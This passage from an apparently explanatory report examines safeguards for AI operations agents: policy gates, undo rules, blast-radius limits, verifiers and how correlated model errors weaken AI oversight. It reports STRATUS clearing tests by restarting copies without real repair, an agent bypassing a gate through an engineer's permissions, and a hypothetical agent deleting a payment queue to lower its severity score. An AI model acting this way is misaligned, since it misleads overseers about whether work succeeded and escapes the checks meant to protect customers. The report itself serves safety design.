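The policy check compares the request with the rules and the system's actual state. In the payment incident, it could reject a request to shut down a machine that holds live order data. The consistency check compares the request with the reasons given for it. It could reject a rollback of checkout whose justification mentions only memory use in the payment service.

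In He and Yu's prototype, the policy check blocked 93% of unsafe requests and the consistency check blocked the other 7%, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. This result is hard to judge without the share of sound requests that passed, because a gate that refused everything would also block every unsafe request. The design also depends on every change going through the gate. An agent that also has an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did, can bypass it.

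A gate can check more when requests have a fixed form. A typed tool accepts a few named fields instead of free text, and code can test each field separately. If the faulty payment release is number 52, a request to roll it back might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Roll back | It is on the approved list |
| Service | Payment | It belongs to this incident |
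| Current release | 52 | It is still running |
| Target release | 51 | It is available and still compatible |
| Copies changed at once | 1 | The limit is one of six |

A general command shell has no such fields. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets its agents write individual commands for Kubernetes, a platform that starts, stops and moves copies of programs. It blocks loops, compound commands and interactive sessions, because it can check one command easily but can't check every possible shell expression. It also forbids deleting a namespace, which would remove a whole group of programs at once. Without these rules, 10.5% of the commands STRATUS issued with GPT-4o would have left the system hanging.

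STRATUS first tries a command as a dry run where Kubernetes allows it. Kubernetes processes the command and returns the result without saving the change. A dry run can catch an invalid setting, but it can't show how release 51 will behave under today's traffic, because no copy of release 51 starts.

### Undoing a change that made things worse

Some bad changes will pass every check, so the system also needs a way back. STRATUS has an explicit rule for this, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. The rule requires a number for how badly the system is doing. For a state *s*, they define severity as

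μ(*s*) = *w*₁·|*A*| + *w*₂·|*V*| + *w*₃·|*L*|

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service-level agreements and |*L*| the loss of capacity, measured in unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers that the designer chooses. If the whole system is unavailable, severity is infinite.

The rule depends on three assumptions. Only one agent can write at a time, and it holds a lock while writing. Undo restores the recorded state exactly. A transaction, the sequence of commands in one repair plan, contains at most *K* commands, and STRATUS sets *K* at 20.

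A mitigation agent records the current state as a checkpoint, runs its commands in order and measures severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the agent commits the transaction, keeping the changes. Otherwise an undo agent restores the checkpoint by working backward through a list of the commands and returning each affected object to its recorded state.

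The paper doesn't fix the weights. If an alert counts 1, a violated agreement 3 and an unhealthy machine 2, a system with four alerts, two violations and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. In an example from Chen and colleagues that starts at 12, the mitigation agent stops new work from going to a machine, moves the running copies elsewhere and adjusts the number of copies. Severity rises to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the agent keeps the changes. A rule that stopped at the first increase would have abandoned a useful repair halfway.

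In another example, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent restores the original state.

The proof that visible severity never exceeds its starting value is short. Call the severity at detection *b*, and suppose that the current state has severity of at most *b*. There are three ways to reach the next state that other agents can see:

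- An agent reads something, which leaves the state and its severity unchanged.
- The mitigation agent commits a transaction, which it may do only if severity is no higher than before, and therefore no higher than *b*.
- The undo agent restores the checkpoint, whose severity was at most *b*.

The first state has severity *b*, so no later visible state can be more severe than the first. This result rules out visible deterioration but doesn't guarantee recovery, because an agent that failed every time and undid every attempt would also satisfy it.

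Chen and colleagues also tested how much undo helps with repairs. They ran STRATUS with GPT-4o on the repair problems from AIOpsLab and from ITBench, another test environment, and then removed undo and retries.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, 13 problems solved | ITBench, 18 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

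On AIOpsLab, retries alone solved one more problem than a single attempt, whereas retries with undo solved seven more. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix on the next attempt. The sample is small, and the results also depended on other settings. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 0.2 lowered the full system's score from 69.2% to 51.3%.

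On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected copies cleared the alerts, because the program that injected the fault didn't recognise the new copies and so didn't inject it into them. STRATUS learned to restart copies one by one, which can pass the test by removing the symptom but wouldn't repair a faulty configuration or a failing disk in a real service. An agent that only restarts things has little to undo, so these problems can't show whether undo is useful.

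Newer models have raised the scores. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS on 90 live problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked the actual state of the system, so clearing an alert was not enough. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, slightly more than the 75.6% repaired by Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model. Clark and colleagues attribute the lead to undo and retry. The number of attempts is consistent with this explanation. STRATUS averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one, and it still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed.

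The advantage disappeared when the researchers added small, unrelated disturbances. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. STRATUS often ran out of time in these tests and averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, so it used its ability to start again much less. Clark and colleagues didn't test STRATUS without undo, and the two agents differ in many other ways. The 2025 ablation is therefore still the more direct evidence for undo, although it used a much older model.

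Success rates also give only indirect evidence about harm. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures recovery separately from task completion, warns that high scores with one injected fault don't guarantee resilience when failures cascade.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers only the severity that other agents see between transactions, but customers also experience what happens during them. In the faulty-version example, the service had no running copies for part of the time and severity doubled before the undo, yet the visible record shows a severity of 15 both before and after. The limit of 20 commands does little to prevent this, since one command can take a service offline. Chen and colleagues based the limit on how many steps the agents needed, not on how much damage a service could tolerate. In their tests, success levelled off after about 15 steps.

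The proof also assumes that the service doesn't change while agents read. In a real incident, memory keeps filling and queues keep growing, so severity can pass its starting value before the agent has changed anything. Outside events can also make the commit rule give the wrong result. The agent will keep a useless repair if traffic happens to fall during it, and may undo a good one if an unrelated fault appears.

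This could happen often in a busy system. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately intense test with about six faults active at once. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one fault. An agent would have trouble telling whether a new alert came from its own action.

#### Effects that survive an undo

STRATUS allows only writes that it has a way to undo, and it replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for its interactions with outside systems. Restoring the payment service's deployment doesn't reverse a charge to a customer's card. A restart also erases memory, including evidence of what filled the cache.

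Retrying an action after an undo can repeat its effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, explains that an agent tends to write a slightly different request after returning to a checkpoint. The outside system treats it as new and may send a second payment. The survey recommends recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result instead of sending the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers expose any rollback mechanism.

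A system can avoid part of this problem by holding changes back until it is ready to commit them. *Cordon* (2026) describes such staged transactions for agents that use tools. Rolling back file changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. A change in live traffic is much harder to stage, because an agent can't learn whether release 51 handles real payments without sending it some.

A service may stay broken even after its configuration is perfectly restored. Clark and colleagues' tests include metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. In one case, services waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retried up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time caused every request to time out, and the retries kept the system overloaded. In the payment incident, if an agent restarts several copies at once, checkout may likewise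 begin a wave of retries that continues after all the copies have returned. Undo restores the number of copies but doesn't stop the retries.

#### Damage that the severity score misses

The severity formula counts alerts, violated agreements and unhealthy machines, but not lost data. If the agent deletes the queue of delayed payments, the queue alert clears, latency improves and severity falls. The agent then commits the change, even though the customers whose payments were in the queue have lost their orders.

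Adding the counts together also lets a reduction in one kind of harm offset an increase in another. With the weights used above, a change that clears four alerts and causes one new violation lowers severity by one point. The rule would accept it even if the violation affected a previously healthy service. A designer can reduce this risk with conditions that no improvement elsewhere can outweigh, such as "no accepted order may disappear".

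#### Other people and programs that make changes

The lock in STRATUS controls only its own agents, not engineers or deployment tools, and Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes no other agent is writing at the same time. Suppose the agent reads that release 52 is running and asks to move the payment service back one version. Before the request runs, an engineer installs release 53, which fixes the cache. Moving back one version now restores the faulty release 52. Undo can cause similar harm. If an engineer adds a security fix to the same deployment during a transaction, restoring the checkpoint may remove it.

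Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this problem with 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a database. They forced another program to make a change just before the agent's write. Writes were unsafe in 45.5% of cases, whether the agent skipped the check or checked first and then wrote in a separate step. Such collisions are much less common in normal operation, but the result shows that an earlier check gives no protection when they occur.

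The check has to be part of the write itself. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards that work this way. None allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared in advance, but the guards differed in how often they blocked safe writes.

| The guard blocks the write if | Harmless changes that caused a block | Operations completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
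| The record's version number has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition required for safety no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

For the rollback, the safety condition would be "release 52 is still running". If an engineer added a note to the deployment record, the version number would change but this condition would still hold, so only the last guard would let the rollback proceed. But that guard depends on a complete list of conditions, and it stopped none of the five hazards that the researchers added outside their list.

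The program around the model should also record the version number, rather than leaving that to the model. When the guard used a number that the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests.

### Limiting the size and pace of changes

The blast radius of an action is how much of the service it could damage. Limiting it reduces the harm from a mistake even when every earlier check has failed. Suppose the payment service handles 120 calls a second, spread evenly over six copies, and a bad release makes every call to a copy running it fail. If the agent changes all six copies and needs five minutes to notice and undo the mistake, 36,000 calls fail. If it changes one copy first, as a canary, about 6,000 fail in the same time. A canary doesn't limit damage to anything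 all the copies share, such as the order database.

Limiting where an agent can act works in a similar way. By Amazon's account, the Kiro incident affected only one service in one region. An agent's permissions can follow the same boundaries, so that the credential for repairing payments in one region doesn't work in another.

Agents also need a rate limit, because a series of permitted actions can do more damage than any one of them. STRATUS may retry a repair nine times, and each attempt is a transaction of up to 20 commands, so a single incident can involve ten attempts and 200 commands. Even if every failed attempt is cleanly undone, customers experience the disruption each time. A limit of two rollbacks an hour, for instance, would stop the agent and leave the next decision to someone else.

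In SRE-Marathon, a policy layer applies several of these limits to the tools that change the system. It checks the target of each action, confines actions to the test environment and enforces limits each time the agent runs. Tian and colleagues then calculate intervention risk as the share of actions that reached outside the affected part of the service or broke a safety policy:

Risk = (*n*(out) + *n*(forbidden)) / (*n*(executed) + *n*(forbidden)).

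If an agent carried out 20 actions, two of them outside the affected services, and also attempted one forbidden operation, its risk would be 3/21, or about 14%.

Tian and colleagues also add up the share of slow or failed requests over the whole run, weighted by traffic, and compare the total with that of a run in which no agent intervened. If the total is higher with the agent, the agent made the service worse overall. This measure includes harm done during a transaction, which STRATUS's severity rule leaves out, because it counts every failed request, even those that fail before an undo.

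These protections take time, and an incident can do more damage during a slow repair. In Clark and colleagues' tests without added disturbances, STRATUS took almost 13 minutes on average and Codex just over six, counting failed runs that timed out as 30 minutes. Faults in SRE-Marathon lasted only four to twelve minutes before the test removed them. The best of the ten methods tested on it scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. A designer therefore has to compare the damage a check might prevent with the damage the incident does while the check runs. A slow test makes sense before a change to the order database, but less so before restarting one of six copies.

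### Checking that the service has recovered

An action usually needs several postconditions, as one of Chen and colleagues' examples shows. A service had started with the wrong program file. All its copies appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Because STRATUS checked requests as well as the state of the copies, it kept investigating, found the wrong file and replaced it. None of the next 120 requests failed.

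For the payment rollback, the postconditions might be:

| Condition | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| All six copies run release 51 | A rollback that stopped halfway |
| Latency stays within the objective for longer than the cache took to fill | A restart that gives only temporary relief |
| Every payment in the delayed queue has a recorded outcome | A queue that the agent emptied by deleting it |
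| Checkout and other connected services are no worse than before | A repair that moved the problem elsewhere |

The second condition can keep the incident open for an hour or more. This doesn't delay the fix for customers, since the rollback has already taken effect. The verifying component should keep the checkpoint until the check finishes, but should not restore it blindly if the check fails. Engineers may have made other changes in the meantime, and the checkpoint contains the faulty release.

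## Is a split system safer than a single agent?

Many of these protections would also work with a single agent. A company can put one model behind a gate, let it change only one copy of a service at a time and undo its failed repairs. Splitting the agent has drawbacks that a single agent avoids, so it has to provide some further benefit.

One system can be safer than another but less accurate. An accurate system usually names the right cause or completes the repair, while a safe one rarely damages the service, even when it is wrong. An agent that repairs 80% of faults but deletes a database once in a hundred incidents is more accurate, but less safe, than one that repairs 60% and calls an engineer for the rest. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make a similar distinction between competence, which is choosing better actions, and assurance, which covers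 authorisation, verification, containment and recovery. They found that improvements in competence were better documented than improvements in assurance in the systems they reviewed. Experiments that compare split systems with single agents have the same bias, and few count harmful actions.

### The case for splitting

The main safety argument for splitting an agent is that each component needs fewer permissions. A single agent holds every permission it might need for as long as it runs, even while it is only reading logs. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) recommends separating a planner from an executor that works under stricter permissions and validation. Xu argues that this reduces the damage a failure can do and lets people approve high-impact steps, but does not measure either effect. A planner without write access can't change the service directly, but the executor can still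 carry out bad instructions from the planner.

Splitting also creates handovers that fixed code can check. In a single agent, the step from "memory is rising" to "roll back release 52" is only text in the model's working memory. In a split system, one component has to pass that step to another as a record, and a program can reject the record if, for example, release 52 went out after latency began to rise.

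A team can also replace one part without touching the others, for example by installing a better diagnosing model and keeping an actuating component that has worked for a year. But the other components may depend on how the old model behaved. When Lu and colleagues replaced Qwen with Sonnet in one agent, failures halved but invented causes roughly doubled. A decision table built around Qwen's output would have received more causes that it had no row for.

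Finally, a separate verifier can judge the result without being influenced by the diagnosis.

### Drexler's bounded services

AI safety researchers had a related debate about far more powerful systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as one rational mind pursuing a goal, which he traced to an idealised model of human decision makers. He argued that advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each performing a bounded task. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services, so building the agent would offer no compelling advantage. In his view, the services would also give people more opportunities to keep control. A service with a defined task and end would not need to search through long-term plans, some of which might involve deceiving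 or overpowering people.

Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Other critics doubted that narrow services could handle tasks with little training data, such as predicting the effects of a new technology. A general reasoner might manage this, but anyone who had one could also use it to replace many narrow services. Another objection was that a business owner may prefer one agent that earns money with almost no supervision to a set of services that somebody has to direct. Drexler's defenders pointed out that he was arguing against a single agent that can learn any task and optimises for a long-term goal, and had not ruled out services that act in the world.

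Operations agents offer a small test of Ngo's dilemma. Diagnostic agents tied to fixed procedures did worse than general models that investigated freely, so weak services did have trouble competing. But a powerful diagnostic component is less dangerous here than the dilemma suggests, because it needs only read access. The dilemma applies more strongly to the component that chooses the repair, since its output leads directly to a change.

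Today's split systems also differ from separately developed services in that a single language model often fills several of the roles, so its blind spots appear in all of them.

### The case against splitting

A component that receives a summary can't know more about the incident than the component that wrote it, unless it looks for itself. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put this in mathematical form. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that one agent passes to another. Since *M* is made from *C*,

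*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The lowest error rate achievable from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*. The proof is short. Anyone who holds *C* can write the message *M* themselves and then apply whatever rule the next agent would have applied, so they can always do at least as well.

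This result describes the best possible use of *C*, but real models overlook things in long contexts. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and predict that splitting helps when a single agent uses its context badly. The inequality also doesn't cover a component that collects its own evidence. For example, a verifier that measures latency after the rollback has information that didn't exist when the diagnosing component wrote its message.

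Each handover between components can also fail. Five components in a line have four handovers, but if every component can message every other, there are ten pairs to test. Suppose the diagnosing component reports that latency began to rise at 14:20 local time. The deciding component searches the deployment log, which records times in UTC, and finds no release just before 14:20. It concludes that traffic must be the cause and adds more copies of the service. Both components work as specified, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem. Separate programs can also interfere with each other's changes, as happened in the October 2025 outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database.

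Splitting the system can also make responsibility unclear. After a wrong rollback, the team that maintains the diagnosing component may point out that it gave release 52 only a 40% chance of being the cause. The team that owns the decision rule may reply that nobody told it to expect uncertain diagnoses. Both can be right, and neither may think it is responsible for adding the missing confidence threshold.

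### How errors add up

A simple calculation shows how much a checker could be worth. Suppose a system diagnoses 70% of incidents correctly, chooses the right action 90% of the time after a correct diagnosis, and executes that action correctly 98% of the time. The share of incidents handled correctly throughout is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.617,

or about 62%. Something goes wrong in the other 38%.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of the faulty chains before they do harm. It misses a fifth of them, so 7.7% of all incidents end with an error that nobody has caught. This assumes that every error is equally visible to the checker. If the checker uses the same model or the same telemetry, it will share some of the errors. Suppose that 30% of errors are common-cause and invisible to it. The share of incidents that are wrong and uncaught becomes

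0.383 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.168,

or 16.8%, more than twice as many. In the payment incident, such an error could come from a broken log collector. The diagnosing component sees no errors from the payment service and rules it out, and the checker looks at the same silence and agrees.

The illustrative figures below vary these assumptions.

| Arrangement | Wrong and uncaught |
|---|---|
| No checker | 38.3% |
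| One checker, no common-cause errors | 7.7% |
| One checker, 30% of errors common-cause | 16.8% |
| Two such checkers, with the same 30% invisible to both | 12.5% |
| A checker that catches every error visible to it | 11.5% |
| One checker, 60% of errors common-cause | 26.0% |

With 30% common-cause errors, improving the checker's skill cannot bring the figure below 11.5%. Going lower requires giving the checker different evidence or a different method, or reducing the number of errors made before the check.

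The gain comes from the checker's independence, and the calculation does not show that splitting the earlier steps is useful. A single agent followed by the same checker would also leave 16.8% wrong and uncaught. If a split meant that the deciding component saw only a summary, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% as a result, the figure would rise to 19.9%. That is far better than having no checker, but worse than a single agent with one.

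The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Recovery from a wrong diagnosis.** Moving work off a failing machine can restore service even if the diagnosis names the wrong part, so some of the 38% would still end well.
- **Difficult incidents.** The calculation treats the three rates as the same for every incident. If the same hard incidents cause trouble at every step, the errors overlap more and the share handled correctly could be anywhere up to 70%.
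- **False alarms.** A checker that also stops 5% of sound repairs would block another 3.1% of incidents. Added to the faulty chains it rightly stops, about a quarter of all incidents would need a retry or a person.
- **The size of the damage.** An uncaught error may waste a minute or lose a day's orders.

The last omission matters most for safety. In the earlier canary example, changing one copy instead of all six cut failed payment calls to a sixth. If every uncaught error were of this kind, getting the same benefit through accuracy alone would require reducing the uncaught error rate from 16.8% to 2.8%.

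### How often do models make the same mistake?

The 30% in the calculation is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the pattern for accurate models, because two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly will appear to share an error.

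The same study tested models as judges of other models' answers. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks its wrong answer as correct. A checking component would pass a faulty diagnosis for the same reason.

Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the similarity of models' mistakes rose strongly with capability, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but another model may miss a larger share of those that remain.

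Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

An operations team could measure how often its own components give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) runs each model five times on every question and pairs each run of one model with each run of the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both runs give the same wrong answer. Suppose a diagnosing model and a checking model each diagnose the payment incident correctly in three runs and wrongly blame checkout in two. Of the 25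 pairs, nine have two correct answers, which leaves 16. Both runs blame checkout in four of those, so the score is 4/16, or 25%.

Correlation also weakens a rule that two components must approve an action. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a bound on the errors that pass such a gate and includes correlation between the approvers in it. A standard formula shows why this matters. If each approver wrongly passes a share *p* of harmful requests and their errors have correlation ρ, both pass a harmful request with probability

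*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two approvers each pass 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. At a correlation of 1, both approvers pass the same 10%, so the second blocks no additional harmful requests.

All these measurements come from questions with a fixed set of answers. An incident has many more possible causes, which makes agreement by chance less likely. But agents that diagnose incidents often blame the service with the most obvious symptoms, so their mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across the possible causes.

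### The largest comparison of teams and single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; not the team that studied correlated errors) reports the largest controlled comparison. It tested 260 configurations of model, task and agent arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, so a team of agents couldn't win merely by using more computing power.

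The single agent worked in one loop. The teams had four arrangements:

- **Independent** agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised** agents reported to an orchestrator, which assigned the work and checked the results.
- **Decentralised** agents debated with each other until they reached a consensus.
- **Hybrid** teams had an orchestrator and also let agents message each other.

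The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's average score. On the finance benchmark, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best reported change | Worst reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
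| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over every benchmark and arrangement, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time and then combine their findings. Planning tasks had to be done in a strict sequence. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into a grid and crafted it. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, but only the crafting agent was necessary, and the other two used up part of the shared budget.

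Incident response probably includes both parallel and sequential work. Several agents can search logs, metrics and traces at once, but the steps of a repair usually have to happen in order. Of the six benchmarks, the command-line one is the closest to operations because it includes system administration, and teams gained almost nothing on it. It had only 20 tasks per configuration, so differences between individual configurations are very uncertain.

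#### Falling returns above 45%

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because fewer failures are left to correct and coordination still takes effort. Current diagnosing agents generally score well above 45% on recorded incidents, which would be a reason not to add more of them.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. It comes from a regression, a statistical model fitted to all 260 results, in which the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The coefficient for this effect was −0.236, with a *p*-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis. But the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for this. The coefficient showing that scores are higher on tasks where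 single agents do well remained significant, but that is unsurprising and is not evidence that the benefit of extra agents shrinks.

The 45% threshold is best used as a rough warning. It depends on dividing 0.040 by 0.236, and the confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which includes zero. The threshold matched the results for about 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but in office tasks, decentralised teams beat a single agent that already scored 62.9%.

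#### What the 17.2 and 4.4 mean

The study reports "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These can't be multiples of the single agent's failure rate, because the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, and even a team that failed every task would have less than twice that rate.

The factors are trace-level estimates. Kim and colleagues analysed the text that agents produced while working and estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination. They measured one value for each arrangement and applied it to every benchmark. They also define a task-level factor, which compares how often the systems fail:

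*A*(task) = *E*(team) / *E*(single),

where *E* is the share of tasks that fail. They put this at between about 1.1 and 1.3. For independent teams, the overall failure rates give 63.0/53.4, or 1.18.

Neither factor measures harm. The trace-level factor also did not independently predict success when the regression included the other coordination measures (*p* = 0.658). Some later papers quote the 17.2 and 4.4 figures without this context, and some credit them to other authors.

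The study also measured how teams fail. Agents forgot established facts in 16% to 25% of the baseline's work and 8.3% of the centralised teams' work. This counts against the idea that splitting always loses context, since an orchestrator can also restore it. Failures that arise only between agents, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Centralised teams and single agents had almost the same overall success rate (46.3% and 46.6%), but the teams took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2. During an outage, the harm from those extra turns could outweigh their benefit.

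The researchers also tried 13 teams of mixed models on web research. On average, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. Using a different model to reduce common-cause errors can therefore lower accuracy. The loss may be smaller if the other model only checks the work, but the study didn't test that.

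These results don't show whether designers should divide permissions, because the experiment divided only the reasoning and gave every arrangement the same tools.

### Equal thinking budgets

Multi-agent systems often do more reasoning than single agents, and this extra reasoning can make the arrangement itself look useful. Tran and Kiela controlled for this by fixing the number of "thinking tokens", the units of text a model may produce while reasoning. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require connecting several facts. The main comparison was with a sequential pipeline, in which a planner divides the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and an aggregator writes the answer.

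| Average accuracy | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential pipeline | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason, so the multi-agent lead means little. With larger token budgets, the single agent did best, although debate nearly matched it by 10,000 tokens.

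With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the pipeline on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. The pipeline also considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which helped it find answers the single agent had overlooked but sometimes misled it.

Tran and Kiela then tested their prediction about badly used context by degrading the information. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the pipeline overtook the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. Ordinary telemetry looks more like the second test, with useful records among many irrelevant ones, so noise alone is a doubtful reason to split a diagnosis. Their study does not cover safety constraints, and its question-answering test involves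 no running service that an agent could damage.

### Tests closer to operations

The most relevant safety experiment would run one model on the same incidents in a live test service, once with full write access and once with divided permissions, and count the harmful actions in each case. Comparing AOI with STRATUS can't replace this experiment because both systems already divide permissions. Two other experiments come close to it.

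#### Three prompts instead of one

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) used an incident much like the payment one. A new release of a login service caused errors on 45% of requests, and the right response was to return to version 2.3.0 and check the database connections. The study compared a single prompt requesting a diagnosis, a plan and a risk assessment with a sequence of three prompts, one for each task. Both arrangements used TinyLlama, a very small model with about one billion parameters.

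The three-prompt version produced "actionable" recommendations in all 116 trials, compared with 2 of 115 for the single prompt. Another 116 of the study's 348 trials simulated a person reading dashboards, using estimated times, so they provide no evidence about real engineers.

The result depends heavily on the scoring. Each answer received

*DQ* = 0.4*V* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*R*,

where *V* is the share of technically possible actions, *S* is specificity and *R* is similarity to the known solution. Every answer scored full marks for *V* and therefore began at 0.4, with 0.5 as the threshold for "actionable". A program measured specificity by searching for items such as version numbers and command names, and similarity by counting shared words. The single prompt averaged 0.403 and the three prompts 0.692.

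The printed prompts differ in content as well as in how they divide the task. The planning prompt asks for version numbers and commands such as `kubectl`, which the scoring program rewards. The risk prompt names 2.3.0 as the previous stable version, but the single prompt doesn't mention it. All 116 three-prompt trials also received exactly the same score, although the model's output was partly random, so the score may have depended very little on what the model wrote.

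The experiment makes it plausible that a very small model follows three simple requests better than one complicated request. It used one incident, and nobody executed the recommendations, so it can't show whether they would have repaired or damaged the service. Neither version could act, so the experiment also didn't divide any permissions.

#### A guard with one agent or several

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tests a software guard for web applications that looks for broken access control, as when a logged-in customer changes a web address to read someone else's records. The guard takes the user's identity from the login session and the record's owner from the database, then decides whether to allow the request. It is not an operations agent, but it does a job similar to the gate in front of an acting component, and the tests count the harmful requests that get through.

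In the main comparison, a single agent blocked 83% of attacks and wrongly blocked 7.9% of legitimate requests, while several specialised agents blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 0.7%. Splitting may not explain the whole gap, because the single agent may have had less information. The 83% is also unstable, because in another set of runs, single agents using three different models each blocked at least 149 of 150 attacks.

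Ndebugre therefore compared a split guard with a single-agent version that received the same facts. Both versions used fixed code for clear cases. For other cases, the split version used separate agents to detect an attack and decide on a response, while the single-agent version gave both jobs to one agent. The two versions performed identically on all six applications, stopping every attack without blocking a legitimate request.

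This doesn't prove that one agent decides as well as two, because the fixed code settled every incoming request. The fallback to a language model was never triggered, so the agents that differed between the versions had nothing to decide. A standard policy engine, a program that applies written rules, matched the guard's decisions on incoming requests when given the same facts. A model was used only to check outgoing responses, where it caught one data leak that the request rules had missed.

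Most of the safety improvement came from the facts and the fixed code. In a test with 55 requests, the guard with fixed code also made far fewer model calls, about four per run compared with 33 for the single agent and 65 for the specialised agents. A gate for the payment service could similarly use a database lookup to check, for example, whether release 51 exists and belongs to that service, regardless of how many agents produced the request.

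## Does splitting protect against hostile telemetry?

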